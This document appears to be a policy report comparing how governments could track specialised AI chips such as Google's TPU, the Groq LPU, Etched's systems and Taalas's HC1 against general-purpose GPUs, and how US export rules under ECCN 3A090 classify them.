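# Tracking specialised AI chips compared with tracking general-purpose GPUs

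## Why governments want to track AI chips, and what tracking involves

Compute governance is the oversight of AI through the chips and data centres that supply its computing power, or "compute". This oversight depends on tracking, which means knowing how many AI chips exist, who holds them, where they are and what their holders use them for. The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). These are programmable parallel processors, originally designed for graphics, that can train and run almost any AI model. Specialised AI chips give up some of that flexibility for speed, lower cost or efficiency. They range from Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which handle many kinds of model, to chips with a single model built into their circuits. Mihai Criveti, an engineer at IBM, expects most companies to eventually use both general-purpose and custom chips.

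Several policies already depend on tracking. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that such export controls assume that someone can check who uses a chip and for what after the sale, that someone will notice if it reaches a forbidden buyer through a third country, and that the buyer cannot get equivalent power by renting it over the cloud or pooling weaker chips. The controls themselves provide no way to ensure any of this. The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), but regulators rely on the figures that developers report and have no independent technical means of checking them. Proposed international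 agreements to limit AI development would require more tracking, since each state would have to check its rivals' chips as well as its own.

### Why chips rather than software

An early report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University focused on the chips needed to run AI because general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets for controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) then made the first full case that chips are good targets in their own right. The paper has nineteen authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes.

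Sastry and colleagues argue that compute matters because developers have kept finding that more of it yields more capable models. The amount used to train notable models had doubled roughly every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, and performance on the training task improves smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. They also argue that four properties make compute feasible to govern.

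Compute is detectable, at least in bulk. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia GPU that much of this literature uses as its standard unit, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and two users cannot use the same processing capacity at once. A published algorithm is neither detectable nor excludable in these ways, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and measure their operations per second, memory and bandwidth. Its supply chain is concentrated, because several of the essential steps depend on very few firms.

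Sastry and colleagues grade compute "high" on all four properties, and no other input scores nearly as well. Data scores low on detectability and supply-chain concentration. A trained model, the output of the process, scores low on detectability and quantifiability. These grades are judgements, not measurements, and the authors acknowledge limits to their argument. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models it runs, a determined state could build one underground, and some narrow models, in biology for example, may be dangerous although they need little compute. The grades apply to high-end data-centre chips as of early 2024, and the authors warn that the supply chain could change.

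In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asks whether governments that one day wanted to restrain AI would still be able to. He wants to act before a dangerous model exists because a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour, are hard to contain. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints, so a state that had deleted a model could not prove it to anyone else.

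Chips do not multiply in this way, but Barnett does not think they will remain a good means of controlling AI for ever. He cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a result that takes 10,000 GPUs today would take about 120 in four years. At the high end, it would take about 170 after one year. This wide range gives little indication of when chip tracking would stop being useful, but it explains why those who favour tracking want to begin soon.

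### The life of a chip

After a company such as Nvidia or Google designs a chip, a tracker must decide from the specifications whether it counts as an AI chip and which rules apply to it. The designer sends the plans to a foundry, a contract chip manufacturer such as TSMC or Samsung, where the tracker must count the chips produced. Sastry and colleagues also propose giving every chip a unique physical identifier at this stage. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor, and their shipments can be checked against the foundry's count. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and HBM in one unit, so the tracker can compare the parts that went in with the units that came out. Server assemblers mount those units on boards and in racks, and the record must then link each chip to a machine. Somebody must also record the buyer at the first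 sale and the new owner at every resale. A chip register, a shared record of chips and their owners, would serve this purpose. At the data centre, the tracker must check that the chip is at its recorded location and establish what it is computing.

Chips made before anyone kept such records have passed through none of these checkpoints. Barnett therefore considers it much easier to track new production than to find chips that sellers have already distributed. Smuggled chips are harder still to find because they leave few formal records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) bases its scheme on this difference, treating bringing new chips under control, finding hidden chips and monitoring known chips as separate tasks. The tasks depend on one another. If every new chip went into a monitored facility, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement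 began; otherwise, they would have to keep searching.

Governments could track AI chips or look for the large data centres that house them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would do both but rely more on tracking chips. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so several modest data centres could do the work of a large one, and secret sites may be hard to find. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, and chips are more closely tied than buildings to the activity the rules are meant to govern.

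### Training and inference

Training sets a model's weights, and inference runs the finished model to produce output. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a cluster of only a few GPUs can run the finished model.

Training also requires much more communication between chips than inference does. Scher and Thiergart give the example of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, trained by groups of 128 H100s. After each batch of data, every group must send its proposed correction to every weight and receive the average of all the groups' corrections. At two bytes per weight, that is about 810 gigabytes in each direction every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. A group of the same size doing inference only receives and sends text, which they estimate at about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less. They roughly estimate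 that techniques for training over slow connections might reduce the training figure 10,000-fold, which would still leave it about 150 times the inference figure.

A scheme meant to prevent dangerous models from being built will therefore focus first on training, which needs many closely connected chips and happens before there is a model to copy. Sastry and colleagues add that once a model exists, regulators have little hope of finding every computer that runs it, and a single use, such as designing a pathogen, can do harm out of proportion to the computing involved. Barnett's preferred regime would leave inference on existing models alone, partly because people would more readily accept a limit on AI if they could keep the systems they already had.

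Inference also matters in some cases. If a dangerous model has already been trained or stolen, a government has to consider every cluster able to run it, including small ones. The same is true if models gain dangerous abilities by using more computation for each answer, or if they can carry out AI research themselves. Inference also accounts for most AI computing. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates of 80 to 90 per cent from Nvidia and 90 per cent from Amazon's cloud business, though Google's figure, measured as a share of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021, was 60 per cent. All of these figures predate the chatbot boom.

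Many verification proposals therefore try to distinguish training from inference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, published in 2025, lists the stage of a model's life that a job belongs to as one of the things a chip might certify, along with the amount of computing done and the details of the model or its data. The distinction matters for specialised chips because some designers build them only for inference. A government might leave such chips uncounted if it wants to track only training, but they could be among the most important chips to count if it wants to track inference.

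### Two expectations about specialised chips

It is possible to look at the same specialised chips and expect the tracker's job to become simpler or to become much worse.

Specialised chips may be easier to track than GPUs, partly because fewer companies are likely to own them. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, says that application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), its term for these custom chips, are hard to sell widely because they are expensive to design and manufacture, and each serves only a specific application, which limits demand. It said that only the largest technology firms had deployed them in their AI products. With so few owners, a register of them would be short. A stolen or smuggled specialised chip should also be worth less than a GPU, which almost anyone can use, because it is useful only to people who want the type of model it runs. It is also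 easier to tell what a chip is doing if it can do few things. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart hope for inference-only chips, as a way to keep the benefits of existing models without the risk of new training runs.

Scher and Thiergart's major condition is that the chips must be impractical for training, not merely good at inference. They concede that this "may prove extremely difficult or effectively impossible" to achieve against a capable state. Some current inference chips lack operations that training requires, but a skilled adversary could approximate those operations or run them on other chips. The point about buyers also holds only while designers keep the chips for themselves or sell them to a few large customers.

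The pessimistic view starts with how chips are made and sold. Nvidia's dominance has made tracking easier, because trackers could learn one company's products and deal with one sales department. Specialised chips come from many designers, each with its own specifications and security features, so Barnett's warning that a more diffuse supply chain would make new chips substantially harder to track seems to apply. Some specialised chips also bypass the production steps where chips are easiest to count. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident in production monitoring partly because few companies make HBM or do advanced packaging for AI chips. But CSET lists storing an entire AI algorithm on a single chip as one way to speed up memory access, and a chip that works like this may need neither HBM nor the packaging step that attaches it.

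Legal definitions are also a concern, because export rules identify chips by numerical performance thresholds, which may fit poorly when a chip's circuits perform one fixed calculation. Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden facilities become much harder to detect as they shrink, because their power draw and cooling equipment start to resemble those of ordinary commercial buildings. Efficiency is one of the main reasons to build a specialised chip, and a more efficient chip can do the same work in a smaller, cooler building.

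Both views extend arguments about AI chips in general, usually made with an Nvidia product in mind, and neither draws on a record of anyone tracking specialised chips and GPUs side by side. Ansari judges the overhead of a proposed on-chip meter against the transistor count of an H100. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that replacing existing hardware would cost $120 billion, assuming 4 million H100s at $30,000 each. Koopmanschap and Barten describe their analysis as "agnostic" about the type of AI chip, but they also measure facilities in H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart come closest to making the comparison, but they treat inference-only chips mainly as something for governments to develop.

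Little published work compares the two kinds of chip directly, so this report has to compare them one tracking task at a time. The same feature may well make a chip easier to track at one stage and harder at another. For example, a chip with a single model built into its circuits might not appear in a count of HBM shipments, but an inspector in the data centre might have very few questions about what it runs.

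## Telling a specialised chip from a GPU

No sharp line separates GPUs from specialised chips. Gupta and Reddie (2023), in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, trace the GPU back to the inefficiency of central processors at arithmetic on matrices (grids of numbers). Computer graphics need a great deal of this arithmetic, so manufacturers added a second processor to do it. AI developers adopted the GPU because neural networks depend on the same arithmetic. However, neural networks use only a fraction of the GPU's operations, so some of its power and complexity is wasted. A designer who wants a faster or cheaper AI chip can start by removing what neural networks do not need.

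Designers of specialised chips differ in how much general-purpose circuitry they remove, and GPUs have become more specialised too. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs contain circuits called tensor cores that only multiply matrices. Its recent models also have special support for transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Anyone tracking chips will therefore learn more from what a chip can do than from whether it is a GPU.

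### Three questions about a chip

One way to tell a specialised chip from a GPU is by whether it can run different neural network architectures. An architecture specifies which calculations a network performs and in what order. A transformer relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to the tokens around it. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, detect small patterns across a picture. State-space models such as Mamba compress earlier input into a running summary of fixed size. A chip that can run all of these will stay useful if AI researchers switch architectures, while a chip that can run only one may become worthless.

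If a chip accepts new weights, an inspector who identifies the chip still doesn't know which model it runs. Two models with the same architecture can behave quite differently because their weights differ, and the chip's owner can replace a harmless model with a dangerous one in minutes.

One difference to check is whether the chip can train a neural network. During training, the hardware works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error, then overwrites the weights with better ones. The chip therefore needs memory for many intermediate results and must store the weights where it can change them. The label "inference chip" covers both chips that physically cannot overwrite their weights and chips that can, but lack the memory, connections or software to make training practical.

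Four well-known designs can be ranked from least to most specialised. Google's TPU can train models, run different architectures and use different weights. The Groq LPU doesn't support training, Etched's Sohu also can't run other architectures, and Taalas's HC1 also can't use other weights. The products that companies have shipped fit this ranking less well.

### Google's TPU

The core of Google's Tensor Processing Unit is a grid of small identical circuits, or cells, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The first TPU had 256 rows and 256 columns of these cells, so it could do 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle. To multiply a matrix of weights by a list of inputs, the chip first places one weight in each cell. The inputs then enter at one edge and move across the grid, while the running totals move down the columns and leave at the bottom as finished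 results. The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it in a whole row of cells, whereas a conventional processor would have to fetch it many times. Engineers call this arrangement a systolic array, because data move through it in regular pulses, like blood pumped by a heart.

Other circuits on the chip carry out the remaining steps of a neural network, and a compiler translates the developer's program into instructions for all of them. The grid is fixed, but the program determines what it multiplies and in what order. The same TPU can therefore run a transformer and later a convolutional network. Google's first TPU, which entered service in 2015, did only inference. The second generation, in 2017, could also train models, and Google now trains its Gemini models on TPUs.

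Gavin Uberti, chief executive of the rival chip start-up Etched, groups TPUs with GPUs. In Analytics India Magazine's *Etched Takes a Risky Bet on Transformers to Topple NVIDIA*, he contrasts his own chip with accelerators from Nvidia and Google, which he says are flexible and can run many kinds of model. TPUs also resemble GPUs in their memory. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, Google's TPU, Amazon's Inferentia and Microsoft's Maia 200 all use HBM, and Microsoft designed Maia as a general-purpose accelerator for various AI models.

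The main difference between a TPU and a GPU for AI work is the software. In its 2024 announcement of Sohu, Etched said that chips which accept arbitrary programs need an enormously complicated compiler, and that AMD, Intel, Amazon and others had together spent billions of dollars on software with little success. Etched had a reason to exaggerate, because it was advertising a chip that would need much less software. But Gupta and Reddie had already argued that AMD's GPUs had a far smaller market share than Nvidia's because their software was worse. A chip may be able to run every architecture in principle even though few customers can make it do so. For a tracker worried about a well-funded state or laboratory, the hardware's abilities are a safer guide than its software, and a TPU's abilities put it in the same category as GPUs.

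### The Groq LPU

The Groq LPU, or language processing unit, is meant to overcome the slowness of GPUs when they write text for a single user. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights, takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Nvidia's H200 GPU can read about 4.8 terabytes per second from its HBM, or all those weights about 300 times, which limits it to about 300 tokens per second for one user. Heise online reports Nvidia's own figure for this model as about 230. Faster arithmetic would hardly raise the limit, which *RPU* (2026), a paper that proposes another inference chip, calls the memory wall. The paper argues that reasoning models make the problem worse because they write long outputs.

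A GPU recovers some of the lost time by batching, which means reading the weights once and using them for many users' requests together. This raises the chip's total output but not the speed each user sees.

Groq's LPU does without HBM and keeps the weights in SRAM, which is memory on the processor itself. According to SemiAnalysis' *scaling the memory wall*, SRAM is extremely fast but takes up a lot of space for each bit, ordinary DRAM is dense and cheap but delivers data slowly, and HBM is a compromise between them. Groq also removed much of the hardware that schedules the work of each part of the chip while a program runs. Instead, the compiler plans the whole calculation in advance, down to when each number will arrive at each circuit. Engineers call this deterministic dataflow, because the same program always takes the same path in the same time.

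Groq has to connect many LPUs to run a large model because each has only 230 megabytes of SRAM, as damnang2 explains in the newsletter survey *the inference chip architecture map*. At one byte per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would need at least 305 LPUs just to store the weights, and more for working memory. The same model would fit, with little room to spare, in the HBM of a single H100. A count of LPUs therefore can't be compared directly with a count of GPUs, even if the chips are of similar size.

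The LPU can run various model architectures, since its compiler can plan the computation for any of them, and it can load new weights into its SRAM. Groq designed it for inference. SRAM is rewritable, so the memory doesn't rule out training, but 230 megabytes leaves very little room for the intermediate results that training has to store.

Nvidia now sells the LPU. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) says that Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to license Groq's inference technology for a reported $20 billion. Nvidia unveiled the Groq 3 LPU in March 2026. Some press reports call the deal a takeover, but it was formally a licence, although heise online reports that Nvidia also took over large parts of Groq's design team. GlobalFoundries manufactured Groq's first LPU, and in 2023 Groq chose Samsung to make the next generation. A tracker used to dealing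 with TSMC, which makes Nvidia's leading GPUs, would have had to look to other manufacturers for these chips.

Other companies have also turned to SRAM. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports that Amazon began a limited preview of an inference system with two kinds of chip on 1 December 2026. The general-purpose Trainium3 processes the user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and a new SRAM-based chip then generates the answer token by token, which depends mostly on memory speed. Amazon says a coding model that generates a little over 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone reaches 2,200 on the combined system. A tracker who classified this system by only one of its chips would get it wrong, because Trainium3 can train models.

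The absence of HBM does not identify one kind of chip either. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of SRAM, about 190 times as much as an LPU has. According to damnang2's survey, d-Matrix pairs 2 gigabytes of SRAM with 256 gigabytes of the cheap memory found in phones and laptops, and Tenstorrent uses graphics-card memory. Both companies avoid HBM because it is scarce, expensive and difficult to package.

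### Etched's Sohu

Etched started in 2022, betting that transformers would take over AI. In 2024 it announced Sohu, which it described as the first chip made only for them. It said Sohu could not run convolutional networks, the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2, the recommendation systems behind Instagram's advertisements, or older image generators. It conceded that its chips would be "useless" if state-space models or any other new architecture replaced transformers. Sohu would not train models, but it would accept the weights of any transformer, from Meta's Llama to the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, and would support small changes to the architecture.

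Etched explained the advantage by estimating how much of an H100 is used to multiply matrices. A circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the result takes about 10,000 transistors. The H100 has 528 tensor cores with 512 such circuits each, or about 270,000 circuits, which use 2.7 billion transistors. That is only about 3.3 per cent of the chip's 80 billion. Etched attributed most of the rest to programmability and said that a chip without it could fit far more arithmetic circuits into the same area. It also claimed that Sohu would keep more than 90 per cent of its arithmetic circuits busy, compared with about 30 per cent on a GPU.

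The calculation is sound, but it does not show that a transformer chip could do without the other 97 per cent. Much of a GPU's area is on-chip memory and connections to other chips, which a transformer chip also needs.

Etched's best-known claim was that a server with eight Sohus could process more than 500,000 tokens per second with Llama 70B and replace 160 H100s. The test used 2,048-token prompts and 128-token answers. The total must include the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. Etched's comparison implies about 25,000 tokens per second for a server with eight H100s. If these were all written tokens, the server would also have to read 16 prompt tokens for each one. That would take about 60 quadrillion operations per second, but eight H100s can perform at most about 16 quadrillion.

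The test also suits a chip with a great deal of arithmetic capacity. Etched denied that memory limits inference on modern models. In its example, a batch of one 2,048-token prompt and 127 tokens of other users' answers needs 304 trillion operations but only 212 gigabytes of reading from memory, so the arithmetic takes longer. That holds for long prompts with short answers, but reading from memory takes longer when a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens to answer a brief question, which is the case *RPU* describes.

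Etched has since shipped a product, but apparently not Sohu, the chip it announced in 2024. In June 2026 Etched (2026) presented a working chip, made by TSMC on a 4-nanometre process, and said that its systems were running DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mamba. The first three are families of transformers, but Mamba is a state-space model, the kind that Etched had said would make Sohu useless. In August Etched (2026) repeated that its clusters were running "non-transformer designs". Neither announcement uses the name Sohu.

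Hamid (2026), a partner at Kleiner Perkins, which invested in the company in August, gives the same account of the change. He writes in *Etched* that the founders' bet on transformers "expanded to inference more broadly". Some of the press still uses the older description. Hardwareluxx's *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip*, which covers the June 2026 system, presents the chip as Sohu, with the transformer structure built into the silicon. Etched's own statements are better evidence of what its systems run, although the company has not said how well Mamba runs or how far the design differs from the original.

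Etched also explains the chip's speed differently now. Its *frontier inference clusters* attributes the current system's advantage to pooling memory across a whole cluster and to running the arithmetic circuits at less than half the usual voltage, which lets the company pack more of them together without overheating. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the system mixes SRAM and HBM. TechPowerUp had listed 144 gigabytes of HBM per chip for the 2024 design. So Etched now devotes much of its design to the memory problem it had played down, and neither pooled memory nor low-voltage circuits require a chip that runs only transformers.

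Etched shipped its first rack in July 2026 to Jane Street, a trading firm, and says it has signed contracts worth more than $1 billion. Jane Street, which is also an investor in Etched and led the August funding round, says it tested the chip and was pleased with the early results. Neither announcement gives a figure for tokens per second, and nobody independent appears to have published a benchmark. The 2024 claims therefore remain unconfirmed, and may never be tested if the chip they described is not the one on sale. The current systems still do only inference (Udinmwen, 2026, *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*).

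No transformer-only chip has been confirmed as a product, despite a well-known announcement, possibly because the risk is too great for a manufacturer. Etched often compared its plan with bitcoin mining, where specialised chips made GPUs uneconomic. TechPowerUp drew the opposite lesson from Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, whose specialised mining chips became worthless once the network changed its method. A tracker can still use the category for chips that may appear later, but should not base its rules on the assumption that Etched's customers can run only transformers.

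### Taalas's HC1

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, presented the HC1 chip in February 2026. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B are built into its circuits, so no software update can replace them with another model's.

The weights sit in mask ROM, a kind of memory whose contents are fixed during manufacture. A foundry builds a chip in layers, with transistors at the bottom and layers of metal wiring above, and shapes each layer using a patterned plate called a mask. In mask ROM, the wiring pattern determines what each memory cell holds, so the chip's owner can read the cells but not rewrite them.

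The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* gives the fullest account of the design, based on interviews with Ljubisa Bajic, the chief executive, and Paresh Kharya, the vice president of products. They describe a "mask ROM recall fabric" in which a single transistor stores a four-bit weight and also multiplies by it, but they do not reveal how. If the claim is right, the model's 8 billion weights need about 8 billion of the chip's 53 billion transistors. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors per bit, so storing the same weights in SRAM would take 192 billion transistors, more than three times the chip's total. This density allows Taalas to keep an entire model beside the arithmetic circuits, without HBM or other external memory.

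The HC1 also contains SRAM because some data must change while the model runs. A transformer stores intermediate results for every token it has processed in a key-value cache, so that it does not have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. The cache grows during the conversation and disappears when the conversation ends.

The SRAM also holds small fine-tuning adapters. Fine-tuning normally means training a finished model further on new examples, which changes its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method that Taalas supports, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction. If W is a matrix of weights with d rows and d columns, the adapted model uses

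W + BA

where B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. Many of the matrices in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million weights each. With r set at 16, B and A together have 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. The method suits a hardwired chip because the fixed circuits can multiply the input by W while the correction comes from rewritable memory, and the chip then adds the two results.

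An HC1 cannot load another model, but its owner can use adapters to adjust the behaviour of the built-in one. An inspector who identifies a chip as an HC1 therefore knows which base model it runs, but not everything about how that model will respond. The base model cannot be trained on the chip, because the mask ROM cannot be overwritten.

Each new model requires a new chip, but SiliconANGLE reports that only two of the HC1's more than 100 layers change, both of them metal wiring, while all the transistors stay the same. Two chips with different models could therefore be nearly identical in size and appearance. According to The Next Platform, Taalas and TSMC have a process that can turn a customer's finished weights into working cards in two months. SiliconANGLE instead gives two months as the time to tape-out, when the designer sends the finished plans to the foundry. Manufacturing would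 come after that and could add several weeks or more. Taalas has not yet shown the process working at scale.

TSMC makes the HC1 on its 6-nanometre process, which is several years old. The chip measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that current manufacturing equipment can print. According to heise online, it needs no 3D stacking, liquid cooling or high-speed connections to other chips.

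Taalas claims that the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens per second for each user. That would be 73 times as fast as an H200 running the same model and almost nine times as fast as Cerebras, for which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 1,936 tokens per second. When heise online tried the public chatbot that Taalas runs on the chip, it got almost 16,000 tokens per second. This confirms that the service is extremely fast, but the test did not measure cost or power use, and heise online knew of no independent measurements at the time.

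The comparison with the H200 also concerns speed for one user, so it does not mean that an HC1 replaces 73 GPUs. A GPU can batch many users together and produce far more than 230 tokens per second in total. The HC1's single-user figure is also not comparable with Etched's 500,000, which is the total for an eight-chip server running a much larger model for many users and includes the processing of prompts.

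Taalas stores the model's weights in a mixture of three-bit and six-bit formats to save space, and acknowledges that this makes the output somewhat worse. Llama 3.1 8B is also small and old. It was released in mid-2024 and can run, slowly, on a hobbyist's Raspberry Pi computer.

It is still uncertain whether the approach can work for the largest models. Kharya told The Next Platform that the next generation would hold 20 billion weights per chip and that a model with trillions would need "few tens of chips". At that density, one trillion weights would take 50 chips and two trillion would take 100, so his estimate holds only for models near one trillion. The Next Platform guessed that Taalas had used about 35 cards for a comparison with DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights, which fits the planned density of 20 billion. The model would need 84 cards at the HC1's density of 8 billion.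 Each chip would also hold a different part of the model, so the foundry would have to print a different pair of metal layers for each. Taalas planned to deploy a second-generation platform, HC2, with a frontier model in the winter of 2026.

### AMD's purchase of Taalas

On 6 August 2026 AMD (2026), Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, announced a definitive agreement to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval. AMD plans to include Taalas's technology in future accelerators and to develop systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs. *AMD-Aktie* (2026), a report on a German stock-market site, says AMD announced the completion of the purchase on 17 November, and DQ Channels' *AMD acquires Taalas to sharpen its AI inference edge* also describes it as complete. AMD has not published a price. A Russian news report, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*, puts it at up to $2.9 billion, of which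 $1.4 billion depends on conditions, but does not name its source.

AMD has not said when the first products will appear or whether they will keep the HC1's limit of one model per chip. If AMD combines hardwired chips with GPUs, a single rack could contain both the least and the most flexible AI chips on the market, and recording the rack as one unit would hide the difference.

The purchase also weakens one reason to expect specialised chips to be hard to track, which was that many small companies design them. Nvidia and AMD, the two leading GPU companies, now control the LPU and the HC1. A tracker who already deals with them could ask about these chips too, although Etched, Cerebras and others remain independent.

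### The designs side by side

Etched has two rows in the table because the chip it announced in 2024 and the system it now sells differ in architecture.

| Design | Can it run other architectures? | Can it load other weights? | Can it train? | Memory | Foundry | Commercial status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU (Nvidia H100) | Yes | Yes | Yes | HBM | TSMC | On general sale, subject to export rules |
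| Google TPU | Yes | Yes | Yes | HBM | TSMC | In use at Google and for rent through its cloud |
| Groq LPU | Yes | Yes | Not designed for it | SRAM | GlobalFoundries for the first generation; Samsung chosen for the next | Nvidia unveiled the Groq 3 LPU in March 2026 |
| Etched Sohu, as announced in 2024 | No, transformers only | Yes | No | HBM | TSMC, 4 nm | No confirmed deliveries in this form |
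| Etched system, 2026 | Yes, including Mamba | Yes | Not designed for it | SRAM and HBM | TSMC, 4 nm | First rack delivered in July 2026 |
| Taalas HC1 | No | No, apart from small adapters | No | Mask ROM and SRAM | TSMC, 6 nm | Demonstration chip; AMD reportedly completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 |

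## Deciding whether export rules cover a chip

Whether an American exporter needs a licence to sell a chip to China depends largely on how much arithmetic the chip can do, both in total and per unit of silicon area. For an Nvidia GPU, the exporter can take almost everything needed to work this out from a data sheet. Specialised chips are harder to assess because these measures don't capture some of what makes them fast. For a hardwired chip such as Taalas's HC1, it is even unclear which calculations count.

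### The test in ECCN 3A090

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, lists AI chips under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090. The entry, which appears in full in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), names tensor processing units, in-memory processors and application-specific integrated circuits as well as GPUs, so being specialised does not by itself exempt a chip.

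The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate calculations the chip can do, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). The formula doubles this figure because the multiplication and the addition count as two operations on data sheets. An exporter can therefore usually get the TPP by multiplying the data sheet's figure, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

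The rules stop exporters from choosing whichever performance figure suits them. Exporters must use the chip's theoretical peak, even if the chip never reaches it in practice, and include all the processing units on the chip. If the chip supports several bit lengths, they must use the one that gives the highest TPP. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, which raises their advertised speed, but exporters leave this gain out of the calculation.

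The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing). Only dies with non-planar transistors count, which in practice means those made on fairly modern processes. Without a density test, a designer could split a powerful processor into small chips that each stay below the TPP limit.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
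|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

A chip that meets any row is covered unless its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. This exception mostly helps makers of gaming hardware, but a small inference chip could also go into robots or desktop computers, and its marketing might then decide whether the rule applies. Paragraph b is milder than paragraph a, because an exporter of a data-centre chip in paragraph b may be able to use a licence exception instead of applying for an individual licence.

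The original rule of October 2022 also included a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. A year later, BIS replaced the original criteria with the simpler paragraphs a and b (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Since then, the basic test for processors has used only a chip's arithmetic performance and its area.

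BIS has changed the list of destinations more often than the test. In November 2026 it removed a worldwide licensing framework, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Licences are now required for China and other countries in several groups of concern, and the new rule extends the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which reports this extension, lists no new limits on TPP or density among the main changes.

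### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

Nvidia's H200 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. Calculating with 16-bit operations gives the same result, because the chip does half as many of them per second. That TPP is more than three times the limit in paragraph a, so the exporter doesn't need to work out the density to know that the chip requires a licence for China.

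The November 2026 rule allows a rough check of the 15,832 TPP figure. It restricts data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. At 15,832 TPP per chip, 12 million TPP equals 758 chips.

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse a licence to send a chip such as the H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits. Its high-bandwidth memory, a form of DRAM, has a bandwidth of about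 4,800 gigabytes per second.

An applicant must also report how many units it has shipped to customers in the United States, and the combined TPP of its exports to China and Macau may not exceed half that of the same product shipped to those customers. It must show that the sale will not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The chips may not go to military users, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who rents computing time on them. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must check the declared specifications, though it may test a sample. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip sent directly from a factory in Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial.

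Critics of the rule doubt that these conditions will work. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, says that the 50 per cent cap would still let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice as many chips as Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. He also cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who found that the certifications would be hard to verify because a buyer can move chips once they are in China. These objections apply to specialised chips too, but the rule's memory limit raises a problem that affects some of them much more than GPUs.

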